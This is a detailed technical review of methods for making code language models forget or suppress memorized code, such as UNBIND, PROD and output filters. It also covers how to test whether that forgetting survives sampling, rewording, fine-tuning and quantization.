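Secrets suit this approach because software can recognize many of them by their form, each one appears in a single place, and a placeholder can replace it without changing the surrounding code. No other program needs that particular string. Chu and colleagues argue that an earlier method for prose, which treated the most surprising tokens as private, would fail on code because programmers invent unusual variable names and keys often follow a regular format.

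A licensed program has no such boundary because its protected expression lies in choices that run through every line, and most of its individual tokens are common. The model could still reproduce the structure if a developer marked only the unusual names for removal, and marking everything would turn CodeEraser into gradient ascent on the whole file. If a GPL file contained a key and the developer marked only the key, ordinary training on the surrounding code could strengthen the model's memory of that licensed code. The fee table is an intermediate case because a person could mark the four rates by hand, but no pattern search would identify 3.15 as confidential.

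### Training a model to write something else

Meeus and colleagues applied NPO and DPO to the 275 Python functions that OLMo-3-32B had memorized, either nearly word for word or functionally. They trained additional weights equal to 0.84% of the model's size for ten passes through the functions. They prompted the model with the code before each function and the function's first line, and trained it to avoid reproducing the memorized body.

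They tested three sources for DPO's preferred alternative:

- **The earlier checkpoint.** The researchers used the function that their reference model wrote for the same prompt.
- **The model itself.** They sampled other outputs from OLMo with a high degree of randomness. For 80 functions, nothing acceptable came out, and they used the checkpoint's version instead.
- **A rewrite.** They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write a different function with the same first line. For 73 functions none of its ten attempts was acceptable, and they again used the checkpoint's version.

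A sample or rewrite was acceptable if it was valid Python, had a BLEU score of at most 0.3 against the original and matched the original's behaviour on at most 20% of the test inputs. The last condition may explain some of the failures, because two unrelated functions that return only true or false will agree on about half the inputs by chance.

NPO and DPO with the checkpoint's versions could both reduce memorization to the level of the reference model, but utility fell from 1 in the original model to about 0.75. With OLMo's own samples, utility was about 0.80 at a similar level of memorization. The rewrites gave the best compromise, keeping utility above 0.9 but reducing memorization less.

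Utility here averages HumanEval, MBPP and the BLEU similarity between the new model's output and the original model's on 200 unrelated prompts, each relative to the original, so it doesn't measure programming ability alone. A model could keep its full score on both benchmarks and still have a utility of 0.75 if it worded its code differently. The reference model's utility is only 0.65, although it has 73% of the original's HumanEval score and 86% of its MBPP score.

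The paper's main text calls the preferred rewrites "functionally equivalent", but the appendix describing the experiment contradicts this. The researchers told Claude to use "an entirely different logic" and rejected any rewrite that behaved much like the original. The appendix must be right about what the model trained on, and the difference changes how to interpret the experiment.

If the rewrites were equivalent to the original code, the model would learn to keep the behaviour and change the text. That might satisfy a developer worried about copyright, but the model would still reveal a confidential price list. With the rewrites that Meeus and colleagues used, the model learns to continue the first line of a memorized function with code that behaves differently. Given `def delivery_fee(city, weight_kg):`, it might write a function that charges by weight band and ignores the city. This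 is a good result because the first line doesn't determine the company's prices, so a model that had never seen them would also have to invent a rule.

For other functions it's a bad result. The rate limiter that OLMo had functionally memorized uses a standard algorithm, and a version that behaves differently on at least 80% of inputs is probably faulty. Training on such examples teaches the model to do a well-known task incorrectly. HumanEval and MBPP might not reveal this, because they test other functions. A more direct check would be to describe each of the 275 functions in full and see whether the model can still write it.

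In both groups of functions, the score for similarity of behaviour fell faster during training than the score for similarity of text. Some of that fall may come from small errors that change the outputs but leave the core logic intact, so the behaviour score may overstate forgetting.

### Outdated library functions

Deprecated functions are an easier target for unlearning than licensed programs. Each has a name, so a simple search shows whether the model has used it, and there is usually a recommended replacement. For example, PyTorch, a machine learning library, has deprecated `torch.norm` in favor of `torch.linalg.norm`. Many old programs in the training data still use `torch.norm`, so models keep suggesting it.

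A model that has forgotten a deprecated function may still not use the recommended replacement. Tran, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs*, applied PROD to StarCoder2-3B with real code that used deprecated functions. The share of outputs with the deprecated function fell from 57.4% to 11.7%, but the share with the recommended replacement rose only from 7.2% to 18.6%. The share with neither rose from 35.4% to 69.7%.

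They then added a second term to the loss, which falls as the up-to-date version of each completion becomes more likely relative to the outdated one. Use of the replacement rose to 51.6%, use of the deprecated function fell to 4.2%, and 44.2% of outputs contained neither. HumanEval scores for the four models they tested fell by between 3.1 and 4.9 points with PROD alone, and by between 1.4 and 2.8 points with the added term, although Tran and colleagues describe general programming ability as preserved without noticeable loss.

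Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, question whether a model should always use the designated replacement. In one example, a program must decide whether an object is close enough to its goal. Of one model's five completions, one used `torch.norm`, one used `torch.linalg.norm`, and three used other functions to compare the coordinates. A model trained to write `torch.linalg.norm` every time would lose the other reasonable solutions.

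Liu and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on three code models with 1.3 or 3 billion weights. They kept a test case only if the model being tested produced the deprecated function in at least one of five attempts, which left more than 7,000 cases. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. "Other functions kept" is the share of other library functions in the original model's five completions that reappeared in five new completions.

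| Method | Deprecated function | Replacement | Other functions kept | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.5% | 19.6% | – | 51.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 2.1% | 3.9% | 21.1% | 42.7% |
| Gradient difference | 5.4% | 35.3% | 36.6% | 51.2% |
| NPO | 13.1% | 27.4% | 36.0% | 53.1% |
| DPO ("I don't know") | 10.7% | 27.6% | 36.3% | 47.0% |
| PROD | 12.9% | 14.8% | 33.5% | 45.7% |
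| Training on random labels | 0.03% | 0.07% | 16.3% | 0.6% |
| AdaLoRA-L (model editing) | 0.8% | 88.0% | 5.1% | 4.3% |

The completions vary by chance, so even an unchanged model would probably score below 100% on "other functions kept". Liu and colleagues included AdaLoRA-L for comparison, although it isn't an unlearning method. It edits selected layers of the model to make the replacement more likely. The edited model wrote the replacement 88% of the time but lost almost all of its general programming ability.

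Liu and colleagues judge gradient difference the best compromise across the three models. It combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on a retain set:

gradient difference loss = −L(forget set) + L(retain set)

The retain set here was unusually helpful because, for each prompt, it contained one of the model's own completions that avoided the deprecated function. The model therefore saw a good answer to each prompt where it had to change its behaviour, much as it would in DPO with a well-chosen alternative. Plain gradient ascent, NPO and PROD had no such examples, so the result may be due as much to the data as to the formula. To do the same for a licensed program, a developer would first have to find or write acceptable alternatives to every protected passage.

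Gradient ascent did much less damage in this study than in Jiang and colleagues' work on whole files. Qwen lost 18% of its HumanEval score, StarCoder2 lost 8% and DeepSeek-Coder lost 1%. The code to be forgotten was much shorter, and Liu and colleagues trained a small set of added weights for five passes instead of ten.

The forgetting also carried over to prompts that Liu and colleagues had held back from the unlearning. After gradient difference, Qwen used the deprecated functions 5.1% of the time on these prompts, about as often as on the prompts it had trained on. The rate on held-back prompts varied by library. It was 21.2% for SciPy, a library for scientific computing, and 2.4% for the machine-learning library TensorFlow.

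Functions deprecated after a model's training data ended were harder to remove than those deprecated before. After unlearning with gradient difference, StarCoder2 still used the later-deprecated functions 16.0% of the time, compared with 3.5% for the earlier ones. For DeepSeek-Coder, the figures were 12.2% and 1.7%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training data presented the later-deprecated functions as good practice and contained little evidence for their replacements. That is plausible, but this group contains only three functions for StarCoder2 and seven for DeepSeek-Coder, so a few that were unusually hard to remove could explain the gap.

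## Suppressing code while the model is running

A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and control the output instead. The simplest method compares what the model writes with a collection of known code and withholds anything that matches. More elaborate methods alter the model's calculations as it writes, making it unlikely to produce the protected code. The memorized code stays in the weights, but the developer may avoid the damage that weight changes often do to programming ability.

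### Checking suggestions against public code

GitHub Copilot has had such a filter since June 2022. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes the original version, which blocked suggestions of 150 characters or more that matched public code, ignoring differences in spaces and line breaks. Users can now choose "Block" or "Allow", according to GitHub's documentation. Under "Block", most Copilot products compare each suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters, with public code on GitHub, and hide the suggestion if they find a match or near match. Under "Allow", Copilot shows the suggestion with details of the matching code.

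GitHub says that typically less than 1% of suggestions match, so programmers lose little when matches are blocked. Many of the matches are probably harmless. GitHub advises users to check that the reporting works by starting a function called `fizzBuzz`, a beginners' exercise with so many published solutions that Copilot's version will usually match one. A sample log entry lists one matching file under the GPL and another with no known licence, yet most programmers could write the same few lines unaided.

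The filter also has gaps. It searches only public repositories on GitHub, using an index that GitHub refreshes every few months, and it doesn't check suggestions that the user has altered. Copilot's coding agent, which works through whole tasks in the background, doesn't support blocking. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) explains that the agent highlights matches in its session log, even when the user has chosen "Block". A programmer who never opens the log won't learn about the matches.

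Filters can also miss short code. The delivery company's fee function has 115 characters, not counting spaces and line breaks, so the 2022 filter would have let a verbatim copy through. The current filter includes surrounding code in the comparison, but that code would be different in another firm's file, so the filter might still find no match.

The main limit of a text filter is that it only compares wording, so it would miss the version of the fee function that uses a chain of `if` and `elif` conditions. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) found that Copilot's filter let through memorized code that wasn't an exact copy, sometimes even when nobody was trying to get around the filter. GitHub may have improved the filter since then, and near matches now count. But a looser definition of a match would also block more code like `fizzBuzz`,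 and no definition based on wording would catch a thorough rewrite.

### Lowering the scores of protected tokens

Instead of checking finished text, a developer can intervene each time the model picks a token. *CopyShield* (2026), a comparison of copyright defences, includes a method called contrastive decoding. It uses a second, smaller model, the specialist, which has trained on the protected works until it overpredicts them. At each step, a program subtracts the specialist's scores from the main model's:

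final score = main model's score − λ × specialist's score

The scores are logits, the raw numbers from which a model computes probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the subtraction. Subtracting logits is equivalent to dividing the main model's probability for each token by the specialist's probability raised to the power λ, then rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1.

In the previous section's PROD example, the model gave the price `3.15` a probability of 0.70, `3.00` a probability of 0.18 and `2.50` a probability of 0.09. Suppose the specialist gives them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and λ is 2. Among these three candidates, the probability of `3.15` drops to about 0.0003, while `3.00` rises to 0.667 and `2.50` to 0.333. These are almost exactly the probabilities that PROD would train into the weights.

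A further rule excludes any token whose probability under the main model is less than a tenth of the top token's. This prevents nonsense in cases like `fees[city`, where the closing bracket has a probability of 0.999, so the rule excludes every alternative and the model still writes the bracket. But the rule also prevents strongly memorized secrets from being suppressed. If the main model gave `3.15` a probability above 10/11 (about 0.91), no other token could reach a tenth of that, and `3.15` would be the only candidate left.

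Shan and colleagues tested a related method, Divergence Decoding, on code. Their version counts three-token sequences in the forget set and the retain set, then shifts the model's scores towards tokens more typical of the retain set. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it cut BLEU against the forgotten code from 0.48 to 0.09, but the model solved 45 HumanEval+ problems, down from 78. Many short sequences in licensed code are also normal Python, so penalizing them makes the model worse at writing other programs.

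### How UNBIND works

Other methods intervene earlier, in the model's internal calculations. Zhang, Hu and Wan (2025) argue that most defences applied while a model is running match surface tokens and may miss paraphrased copies. Their method, *SCOPE*, instead suppresses a set of internal features linked to copyrighted text. UNBIND (Shan and colleagues, September 2026) applies a similar idea to code.

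At each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called a hidden state, which later layers use to predict the next token. UNBIND changes the hidden states at one layer, such as layer 23 (counting from zero) of Qwen's 28. Its three parts are a detector, an output direction and a gate.

The detector estimates whether the model is working on code from the forget set. To build it, Shan and colleagues ran the model on forget code and retain code and recorded the hidden states. They could have used the difference between the two groups' averages, but some numbers in a hidden state vary so much that a difference in averages says little about any single state. They therefore used a method called Fisher's discriminant:

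w ∝ C⁻¹(μ_f − μ_r)

Here μ_f and μ_r are the average states for forget and retain code, and C is the variation within the groups plus a small term that stabilizes the calculation. Suppose the forget states average 4 units higher than the retain states on one number, whose variance is 16, and 1 unit higher on another, whose variance is 0.25. If the two numbers vary independently, the detector divides each difference by its variance, which gives weights of 0.25 and 4, so it relies mainly on the smaller but more consistent difference.

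For a hidden state h, the detector's activation is

a(h) = max(w·h − s, 0)

where s is the average score of retain code. The activation is zero for a state that scores no higher than average retain code, and it grows as the score rises above that.

The output direction, v, determines how to change the state. Moving the state against w would lower the detector's score, but wouldn't necessarily make the protected token less likely. Shan and colleagues therefore calculated the gradient g of the loss at each position in the forget code, which shows how small changes to the hidden state affect the probability of the true next token. They chose the direction u, of length 1, that minimizes

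average of (h·u) × (g·u)

Shrinking a state along u changes the loss by roughly −(h·u)(g·u) times the step size, so the direction with the lowest average (h·u)(g·u) should raise the loss on the forget code the most. The direction could still point either way, so the sign was chosen so that subtracting v makes the protected tokens less likely.

The gate, m(h), is 1 if the activation reaches a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The complete update is

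new h = h − κ × m(h) × a(h) × v

If the detector responds strongly enough, UNBIND moves the hidden state in the direction opposite to v, by a distance proportional to the response. Otherwise, it leaves the state unchanged. The strength κ was 20 in the main experiments.

Suppose s is 1.0 and τ is 0.4. While the model is writing the fee table, a state scores 1.5. Its activation is 0.5, so the gate opens and the state moves 20 × 0.5 = 10 units. In a sorting routine, a state scores 1.2. Its activation of 0.2 is below the threshold, so UNBIND leaves the state unchanged.

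Shan and colleagues used separate calibration data to choose the threshold and strength from 28 combinations. They rejected any combination that affected the retain code beyond fixed limits, for example by raising its average loss by more than 0.01. They then chose the remaining combination that made the forget code least likely. The finished module consists of two vectors and three numbers, and it adds very little computation.

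Their tests of the parts suggest that each is necessary. When they used the simpler detector based on averages, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose on the retain code from between 1.7 and 3.0 to between 10 and 220. When they removed the gate and changed every state, the models solved no MBPP+ problems in three of the four settings and only 37 in the fourth.

### Fourteen methods compared

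Shan and colleagues compared UNBIND with fourteen other methods on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and CodeLlama-7B. They took the code from The Stack and from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of functions with descriptions. In each of the four settings, they first trained the model on the 300 forget examples, mixed with retain code, for eight to ten passes. They therefore tested the methods on recently and deliberately planted memories, as in the tests of PROD.

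UNBIND reduced BLEU on the forget set by 97.3% to 99.1%. The models solved at most two fewer HumanEval+ problems and at most six fewer MBPP+ problems than before. The table compares UNBIND with some of the other methods for Qwen on CodeSearchNet. The combined score, explained below, runs from 0 to 100.

| Model or method | BLEU on forget set | HumanEval+ (of 164) | MBPP+ (of 378) | Combined score |
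|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.4847 | 78 | 225 | 0 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.0907 | 71 | 227 | 88.66 |
| UNBIND | 0.0042 | 76 | 219 | 98.78 |
| SimNPO-KL | 0.0984 | 79 | 220 | 88.23 |
| FLAT | 0.0761 | 43 | 200 | 82.08 |
| PROD | 0.2302 | 64 | 212 | 67.22 |
| CodeEraser | 0.3872 | 82 | 227 | 33.49 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0041 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PROD did much worse here than in its developers' own tests, where it looked strong. It reduced BLEU on the forget set by 53% in this setting and by 10% to 33% in the other three. CodeEraser reduced it by only 2% to 20%. CodeEraser was designed for a different task, and Shan and colleagues had to mark the whole continuation as the secret instead of a short key. They also ran both methods for only 10 to 13 weight updates. More updates might have removed more, but when the researchers varied the strength of the methods, several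 reached low BLEU only when the model also lost a lot of programming ability.

Gradient difference has a slightly lower BLEU than UNBIND in the table, but only because the model no longer produced working code. The model's perplexity on retain code rose from 3 to more than 26,000. On The Stack, with fewer updates, the same method reduced BLEU by 60% and left Qwen's benchmark scores intact. GSS, another method that intervenes in hidden states, had the lowest BLEU of all (0.000014) when applied to CodeLlama on CodeSearchNet, but that model also solved no problems.

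UNBIND had the best combined score in all four settings, but its lead was sometimes small. For CodeLlama on The Stack, FLAT, which trains the model towards a stock reply, scored 97.68 against UNBIND's 98.77.

Shan and colleagues also tried to extract each of the 300 targets, using up to 30 completions from several kinds of prompt. The original models reproduced at least 50 consecutive tokens from between 188 and 262 targets, depending on the setting. With UNBIND active, they did so for at most two. Suppression had little effect on related code. On retain code similar in purpose to the forget set, the loss rose by no more than 0.5% for Qwen and by about 2.5% for CodeLlama on The Stack.

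The benchmark results don't show how much programming ability a model at full strength would lose under UNBIND. Qwen solved 121 HumanEval+ problems before the researchers trained it on the forget and retain code, but only 78 or 91 afterwards, depending on the corpus. UNBIND then kept nearly all of that reduced ability.

### Scoring below a model that never saw the code

The combined score ranks UNBIND ten points above the model retrained without the forget set, which is the standard that unlearning is supposed to meet. The score is

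combined score = 100 × 2FU / (F + U)

F is the proportional fall in BLEU on the forget set. U is the remaining utility, which averages perplexity on retain code, BLEU on retain code and the two benchmark results, each as a ratio to the original model. Gains above the original don't count. For the retrained model, F is 1 − 0.0907/0.4847 = 0.8129 and U is 0.9750, which gives a score of 88.66. For UNBIND, F is 0.9913 and U is 0.9844, which gives 98.78.

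Most of the gap comes from F, which rewards a method for reducing BLEU all the way to zero. A perfect unlearning method, which would match the retrained model's BLEU and lose no utility, would score only 89.7 in this setting. For Qwen on The Stack, where the retrained model's BLEU was 0.0872 and the original's was 0.1531, it would score 60.2. Divergence Decoding scored 75.6 there, although it cut the number of MBPP+ problems solved from 233 to 151.

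Even a model that never trained on the forget set would predict some of it correctly, so the target score should not be zero. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) call the goal of matching such a model "untraining", and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour using a few examples of it. For unlearning, the right comparison is a model that never trained on any instance of the behaviour, which for the fee function would include every copy and rewrite. That model might score below 0.09, but it would still know Python, and its guesses would overlap with the original in places.

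A score of 0.004 therefore shows that UNBIND makes the model avoid the code, but not that it returns the model to the state it would have been in without that code. The extraction test shows the same pattern. The retrained Qwen model reproduced at least 50 consecutive tokens from 11 CodeSearchNet targets and 50 Stack targets, while UNBIND allowed this for no CodeSearchNet targets and one Stack target. To avoid particular code, a system has to hold some information about it. Bogen and colleagues make this point about output filters, which can block pictures of Spiderman only if they can recognize him. In UNBIND, part of that information is in the detector, which Shan and colleagues built from the forget set.

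SimNPO-KL, a variant of NPO that penalizes changes to the model's predictions on retain code, gave the best match to the retrained model in the table. Its BLEU on the forget set was 0.0984, against 0.0907 for the retrained model, and its benchmark scores were close to the original model's. It did less well on CodeLlama with CodeSearchNet, where it cut the number of MBPP+ problems solved from 125 to 77. For Qwen on The Stack, FLAT came closest to the retrained model's BLEU. An average BLEU similar to the retrained model's is better evidence of forgetting than the lowest possible score, though it doesn't prove that the two models behave alike on each function.

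The retrained model is an imperfect reference because it skipped the forget set only during the extra training. Both corpora consist of public code, so the pretraining data for Qwen and CodeLlama may have included some of the same functions. Before any extra training, Qwen had a BLEU of 0.0847 on the CodeSearchNet targets. Shan and colleagues caution that this score alone doesn't show memorization, since general skill could also explain it. If memorization does account for part of the score, a model never trained on the code would score lower than the retrained model, and some of UNBIND's extra reduction would be justified.

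### Whether the behaviour is gone too

Shan and colleagues used only textual measures, BLEU and exact runs of tokens, to test whether the model reproduced the forget set. They also ran the model's code on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, but those problems are unrelated to the forget set. They did not test whether the suppressed model could still write functions that behave like the forgotten ones. This is a serious omission because comparing text misses most matches in behaviour, as Meeus and colleagues showed.

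The BLEU scores offer indirect evidence of whether the model was rewriting the forgotten functions. Shan and colleagues use a version of BLEU that replaces a zero share of matching sequences with 1 divided by twice the number of sequences in the output. Under this rule, the rewritten fee function scores about 0.05 even though it shares no three-token sequence with the original, because it still contains the same cities, prices and punctuation. UNBIND's average for Qwen was 0.0042, less than a tenth of that. The model is therefore unlikely to have been rewriting many of the forgotten functions in this way, although an average could hide a few cases.

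By the same calculation, an output of 128 tokens, the maximum allowed, scores 0.0040 if it shares no token with the original, not even a bracket or an equals sign. Almost any normal attempt at the same function would score higher, unless it was much shorter than the original. UNBIND's average is so close to 0.0040 that the model was probably producing very short or abnormal output for many of the prompts, rather than a different working function.

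If so, a programmer who needed a function like one in the forget set would get nothing useful, and the benchmarks wouldn't reveal this. The small rise in loss on related code suggests that this is uncommon, but loss measures how well the model predicts existing code, not whether it can write a working function. Giving the suppressed model full descriptions of the forgotten functions would show whether it can still write them, and giving it only their first lines would show whether it still reveals details missing from the prompt.

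### When anyone can leave the module out

Shan and colleagues use "unlearning" to mean the model's behaviour while the intervention is active. Without the module, the model's BLEU on the forget set returns to 0.4847, because the weights never changed. Removing the specialist from contrastive decoding likewise restores the original behaviour, and *CopyShield* describes the method as fully reversible.

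Reversibility is useful to a company that runs a model on its own computers. Customers only send prompts and receive text, so they can't switch the module off. The company can add suppression soon after a complaint, without retraining, and remove it if the complaint fails or the parties agree on a licence.

Suppression gives much less protection once the weights are public. Anyone can download both models used in the UNBIND experiments. A developer could publish the module with the weights, but standard software would load the weights without it, so a user could lose the protection by accident. If the delivery company's prices were confidential, publishing the weights would make the prices available to anyone who ran the model without the module.

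Suppressing code may also have different legal consequences from removing it. If Cooper and Grimmelmann are right that a model containing a memorized work is a copy of it, a developer who publishes the weights distributes that copy with or without the module. Bogen and colleagues conclude that suppression would probably not satisfy a law that required removing training data. It might satisfy a law concerned only with output, perhaps depending on whether the protected material appears in normal use or only after unusual efforts to obtain it.

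## Testing whether forgetting lasts and what ability remains

Most of the forgetting scores so far come from one answer to a fixed prompt, given by a model that hasn't been changed since the intervention. In practice, people ask for several answers, word their requests differently, train models further and compress them to run on cheaper computers. A claim that a model has forgotten the delivery company's prices should hold under all these conditions. Researchers have run few such tests on code, so most of the evidence concerns facts in ordinary language.

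### Repeated sampling

Greedy decoding hides every token except the most probable one. Suppose that after unlearning, a model that has written `"Hull":` gives `3.00` a probability of 0.60 and the true price, `3.15`, a probability of 0.05. Under greedy decoding it never writes the true price. If it picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, it writes `3.15` once in 20 attempts. When the chance on each attempt is q, the chance of at least one leak in k attempts is

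1 − (1 − q)^k

which is 79% for 30 attempts at 0.05 each. For copyright, one copy among 30 outputs is still a copy. A competitor looking for the price would have a harder time, because nothing marks the right answer among the wrong ones.

In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used six unlearning methods to try to make three language models with 8 to 32 billion weights forget facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. Of the questions on which unlearning had apparently worked, they counted how many the model answered correctly after a change. The table gives the range across the three models for direct questions. RMU trains a model so that its hidden states for the forgotten text move towards a random direction. The task vector method trains a copy of the model on the unwanted data and subtracts the resulting change in weights.

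| Method | Recovered by sampling | Recovered by quantization |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 18% to 83% | 78% to 86% |
| NPO | 30% to 49% | 82% to 87% |
| Task vector | 16% to 33% | 39% to 66% |
| RMU | 32% to 74% | 18% to 59% |

Some of the answers recovered by sampling may be correct by chance, since a model that guesses often enough will sometimes name the right country. The models learned the Wikidata facts in their original training, so there was no reference model trained without those facts for measuring how often guessing succeeds.

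Shan and colleagues used a retrained model as the reference in their repeated-extraction test on code. On CodeSearchNet, the retrained Qwen model still reproduced long passages from 11 of the 300 targets, compared with 63 for PROD, 9 for FLAT and 7 for SimNPO-KL. On The Stack, the retrained model did so for 50 targets, compared with 144 for PROD, 59 for FLAT and 77 for SimNPO-KL.

### Changed prompts

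A model may fail on the question it was trained to avoid and still answer a paraphrase. TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors, includes reworded versions of its questions. *TULIP* (2026) reports that forget quality for the unlearning method NPO and its variant SimNPO dropped sharply on the reworded questions.

Indirect questions are a harder test, because a model that no longer gives a person's nationality may still name the continent their country is on. Qian and colleagues found that NPO reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 72% on direct questions, but by only 27% on questions that require reasoning backwards from a false consequence. Even repeating the key words of a direct question recovered 25% to 34% of the facts that NPO had apparently removed.

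An indirect request might ask for tests of the fee function instead of the function itself. If the model writes `assert delivery_fee("Hull", 1) == 3.50`, anyone who knows the charge per kilo can work out the Hull price. Shan and colleagues reworded their instructions and supplied longer openings, and Jiang and colleagues also tried longer openings. Both were trying to obtain the original text, so neither experiment would have caught this kind of leak.

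### Further training

To test whether unlearning has removed the fee table from a model, researchers can train the model on the delivery company's other files. This extra data must leave out the prices, or the model could simply learn them again. If the model then produces the prices again, its weights must still have held them.

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) tested NPO and RMU on Qwen2.5-14B, an open language model, using WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The table gives accuracy on the questions the model should no longer be able to answer. Guessing would score 25%.

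| State of the model | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 36% | 32% |
| After training on the forgotten subject | 69% | 79% |
| After training on maths problems | 60% | 32% |
| After training on relations between sentences | 70% | 35% |
| After training on film reviews | 53% | 36% |
| After quantization | 36% | 29% |

The second row is weaker evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning. The extra training used text from the forget set, so the model may have learned some of the material from that text, and the comparison doesn't include a model that had never seen it. Film reviews, however, contain no biology, so when training on them raised the NPO model's accuracy from 36% to 53%, the biology knowledge must already have been in the model.

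Companies often fine-tune open code models on their own repositories. Doing so could accidentally undo someone else's unlearning, even if the company has no copy of the forgotten code.

Forgetting lasts longer with some methods. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) retrained models on one set of facts and tested them on another, recording the worst result over ten passes through the retraining data. On Llama-3.1-8B, their method left correct answers to biology questions with an average probability of 1.7% per token, and retraining raised it to only 3.3%. Across three models and five datasets, the reduction that remained after retraining was 4 to 40 times as large as with the best competing method.

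That multiple partly reflects how little the rival methods achieved. Sondej and colleagues stopped every method once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a small fixed amount, and some rival methods had barely begun to unlearn by then. The surviving reduction was also small in some cases, such as about 13% per token for harmful replies about animals. Sondej and colleagues point out that this reduction compounds, leaving a particular 50-token reply with about 0.1% of its original probability. That would be a strong result for verbatim code, but it is less reassuring for a behaviour, because a model can express the same behaviour in many other replies.

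### Quantization

Developers often store each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, show how this can cancel an edit. Quantization rounds a weight w to a multiple of a step Δ:

rounded weight = Δ × round(w / Δ)

Suppose quantization rounds weights to the nearest 0.10, and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.43 to 0.41. Both values round to 0.40, so the edit disappears. A change to 0.34 would survive because 0.34 rounds to 0.30. Methods that protect utility tend to make small changes, which are the most likely to disappear.

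According to *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025), a 2024 study found that rounding a model's weights to 8 or 4 bits could increase the retention of supposedly forgotten knowledge up to fourfold. Fan and colleagues found a larger effect after using NPO to make a model forget the Harry Potter books. The model's knowledge score on the books was 2.1 at both full precision and 8 bits, but 30.3 at 4 bits. On WMDP, however, accuracy after NPO stayed at 28% at every precision.

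The size of the edit may explain the difference. After unlearning on WMDP, the NPO model scored 46% on a general knowledge test, while the RMU model scored 60%. NPO evidently changed its model a great deal, perhaps too much for rounding to undo. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) found a similar conflict when they tested seven methods on an 8-billion-weight Llama model. No method combined strong forgetting, high utility and resistance to 4-bit quantization, and once a model became resistant, its accuracy on the retain set collapsed.

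Newer methods still give mixed results. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that its method keeps memorization low when the model is quantized to 4 bits. On the Harry Potter books, the score for verbatim memorization hardly changed. On news articles, it rose from 1.1 to 5.8, about five times as high but still low.

The main experiments on PROD and UNBIND include neither further training nor quantization, and few published studies test either on unlearned code models. Results on ordinary language raise particular concern about CodeEraser. Chu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000003, and their method preserved nearly all of Qwen's HumanEval score. Both suggest a small edit, which rounding might undo. UNBIND doesn't edit the weights, but its detector might no longer recognize the forget code after quantization shifts the hidden states.

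### Activation patching

All of these tests depend on extracting the knowledge, so a failed attempt is weak evidence that it is gone. With activation patching, a researcher instead examines the model's internal states by running two models on the same text, copying a hidden state from one into the other, and observing how the second model's prediction changes.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, turn this into a score that uses the unlearned model, a reference model and the full model from before unlearning. For the fee function, the test would work like this:

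1. Run the full model on the text up to `"Hull":` and record the log-probability of `3.15`.
2. Run the reference model on the same text, copy its hidden state at one layer into the full model, and let the full model finish. The log-probability falls by an amount D₁, because the reference model's state doesn't contain the price.
3. Do the same with the unlearned model's state, and call the fall D₂.
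4. Calculate D₂/D₁, counting anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1.

If the unlearned model's state still carries the price, the full model can read it, so D₂ is close to zero. If the price is gone, D₂ is about as large as D₁. The final score averages the ratio over the layers where D₁ exceeds 0.05, giving each layer a weight of D₁:

depth score = Σ D₁ × (D₂/D₁) / Σ D₁

A score of 0 means that the knowledge is intact, and 1 means that it is as absent as in the reference model.

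One of Lee and colleagues' examples is a model trained to answer "I don't know" about an invented author of historical fiction. At layer 13, the reference model's hidden state lowered the log-probability of the genre by 1.299, while the unlearned model's lowered it by only 0.299. The ratio is 0.23, so most of the knowledge was still there. The score over all layers was 0.209. The logit lens, a simpler test that converts each hidden state directly into token probabilities, gave 0.801 for the same example, which suggests that the knowledge was mostly gone. Unlearning had apparently changed the hidden states so that direct conversion no longer worked, but the full model's later layers could still interpret them.

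To check the depth score, Lee and colleagues used 30 models trained on the facts and 30 trained without them. The model that hadn't seen the facts scored higher in about 97% of pairs, and a cut-off of 0.77 separated the two groups best. They then scored the best configuration of each of eight unlearning methods, chosen without using the depth score. Six of the eight scored below 0.77, including NPO at 0.62 and gradient difference at 0.52.

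*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such results. The last stage of a model, which turns hidden states into words, can keep a fact out of the output while earlier layers still encode it. UNBIND would be an extreme case because on Qwen it intervenes at layer 23. For any given text, the states in layers 0 to 22 are therefore identical to the original model's, and D₂ would be exactly zero in all of them.

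Lee and colleagues designed the depth score for short answers such as names and dates, and tested it only on TOFU. It could suit a price or an access key, but no single token in a licensed program represents the program's structure. The score also requires a reference model. Without one, D₂ alone ranks unlearned models in nearly the same order but doesn't show how much forgetting is enough. And because the ratio is capped at 1, the score can't distinguish a model that has forgotten the right amount from one whose hidden states are badly damaged.

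### What 164 problems can detect

The usual test of ability is HumanEval, with its 164 problems. If these are a random sample of similar problems, the 95% margin of error for a pass rate p on n problems is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model solves half of 164 test problems, the 95% margin of error on its score is 1.96 × √(0.25/164), or 7.65 percentage points. A score of 50% is therefore compatible with a true ability from about 42% to 58%. If researchers tested the original and unlearned models on separate sets of 164 problems, the margin for the difference between their scores would be 10.8 points.

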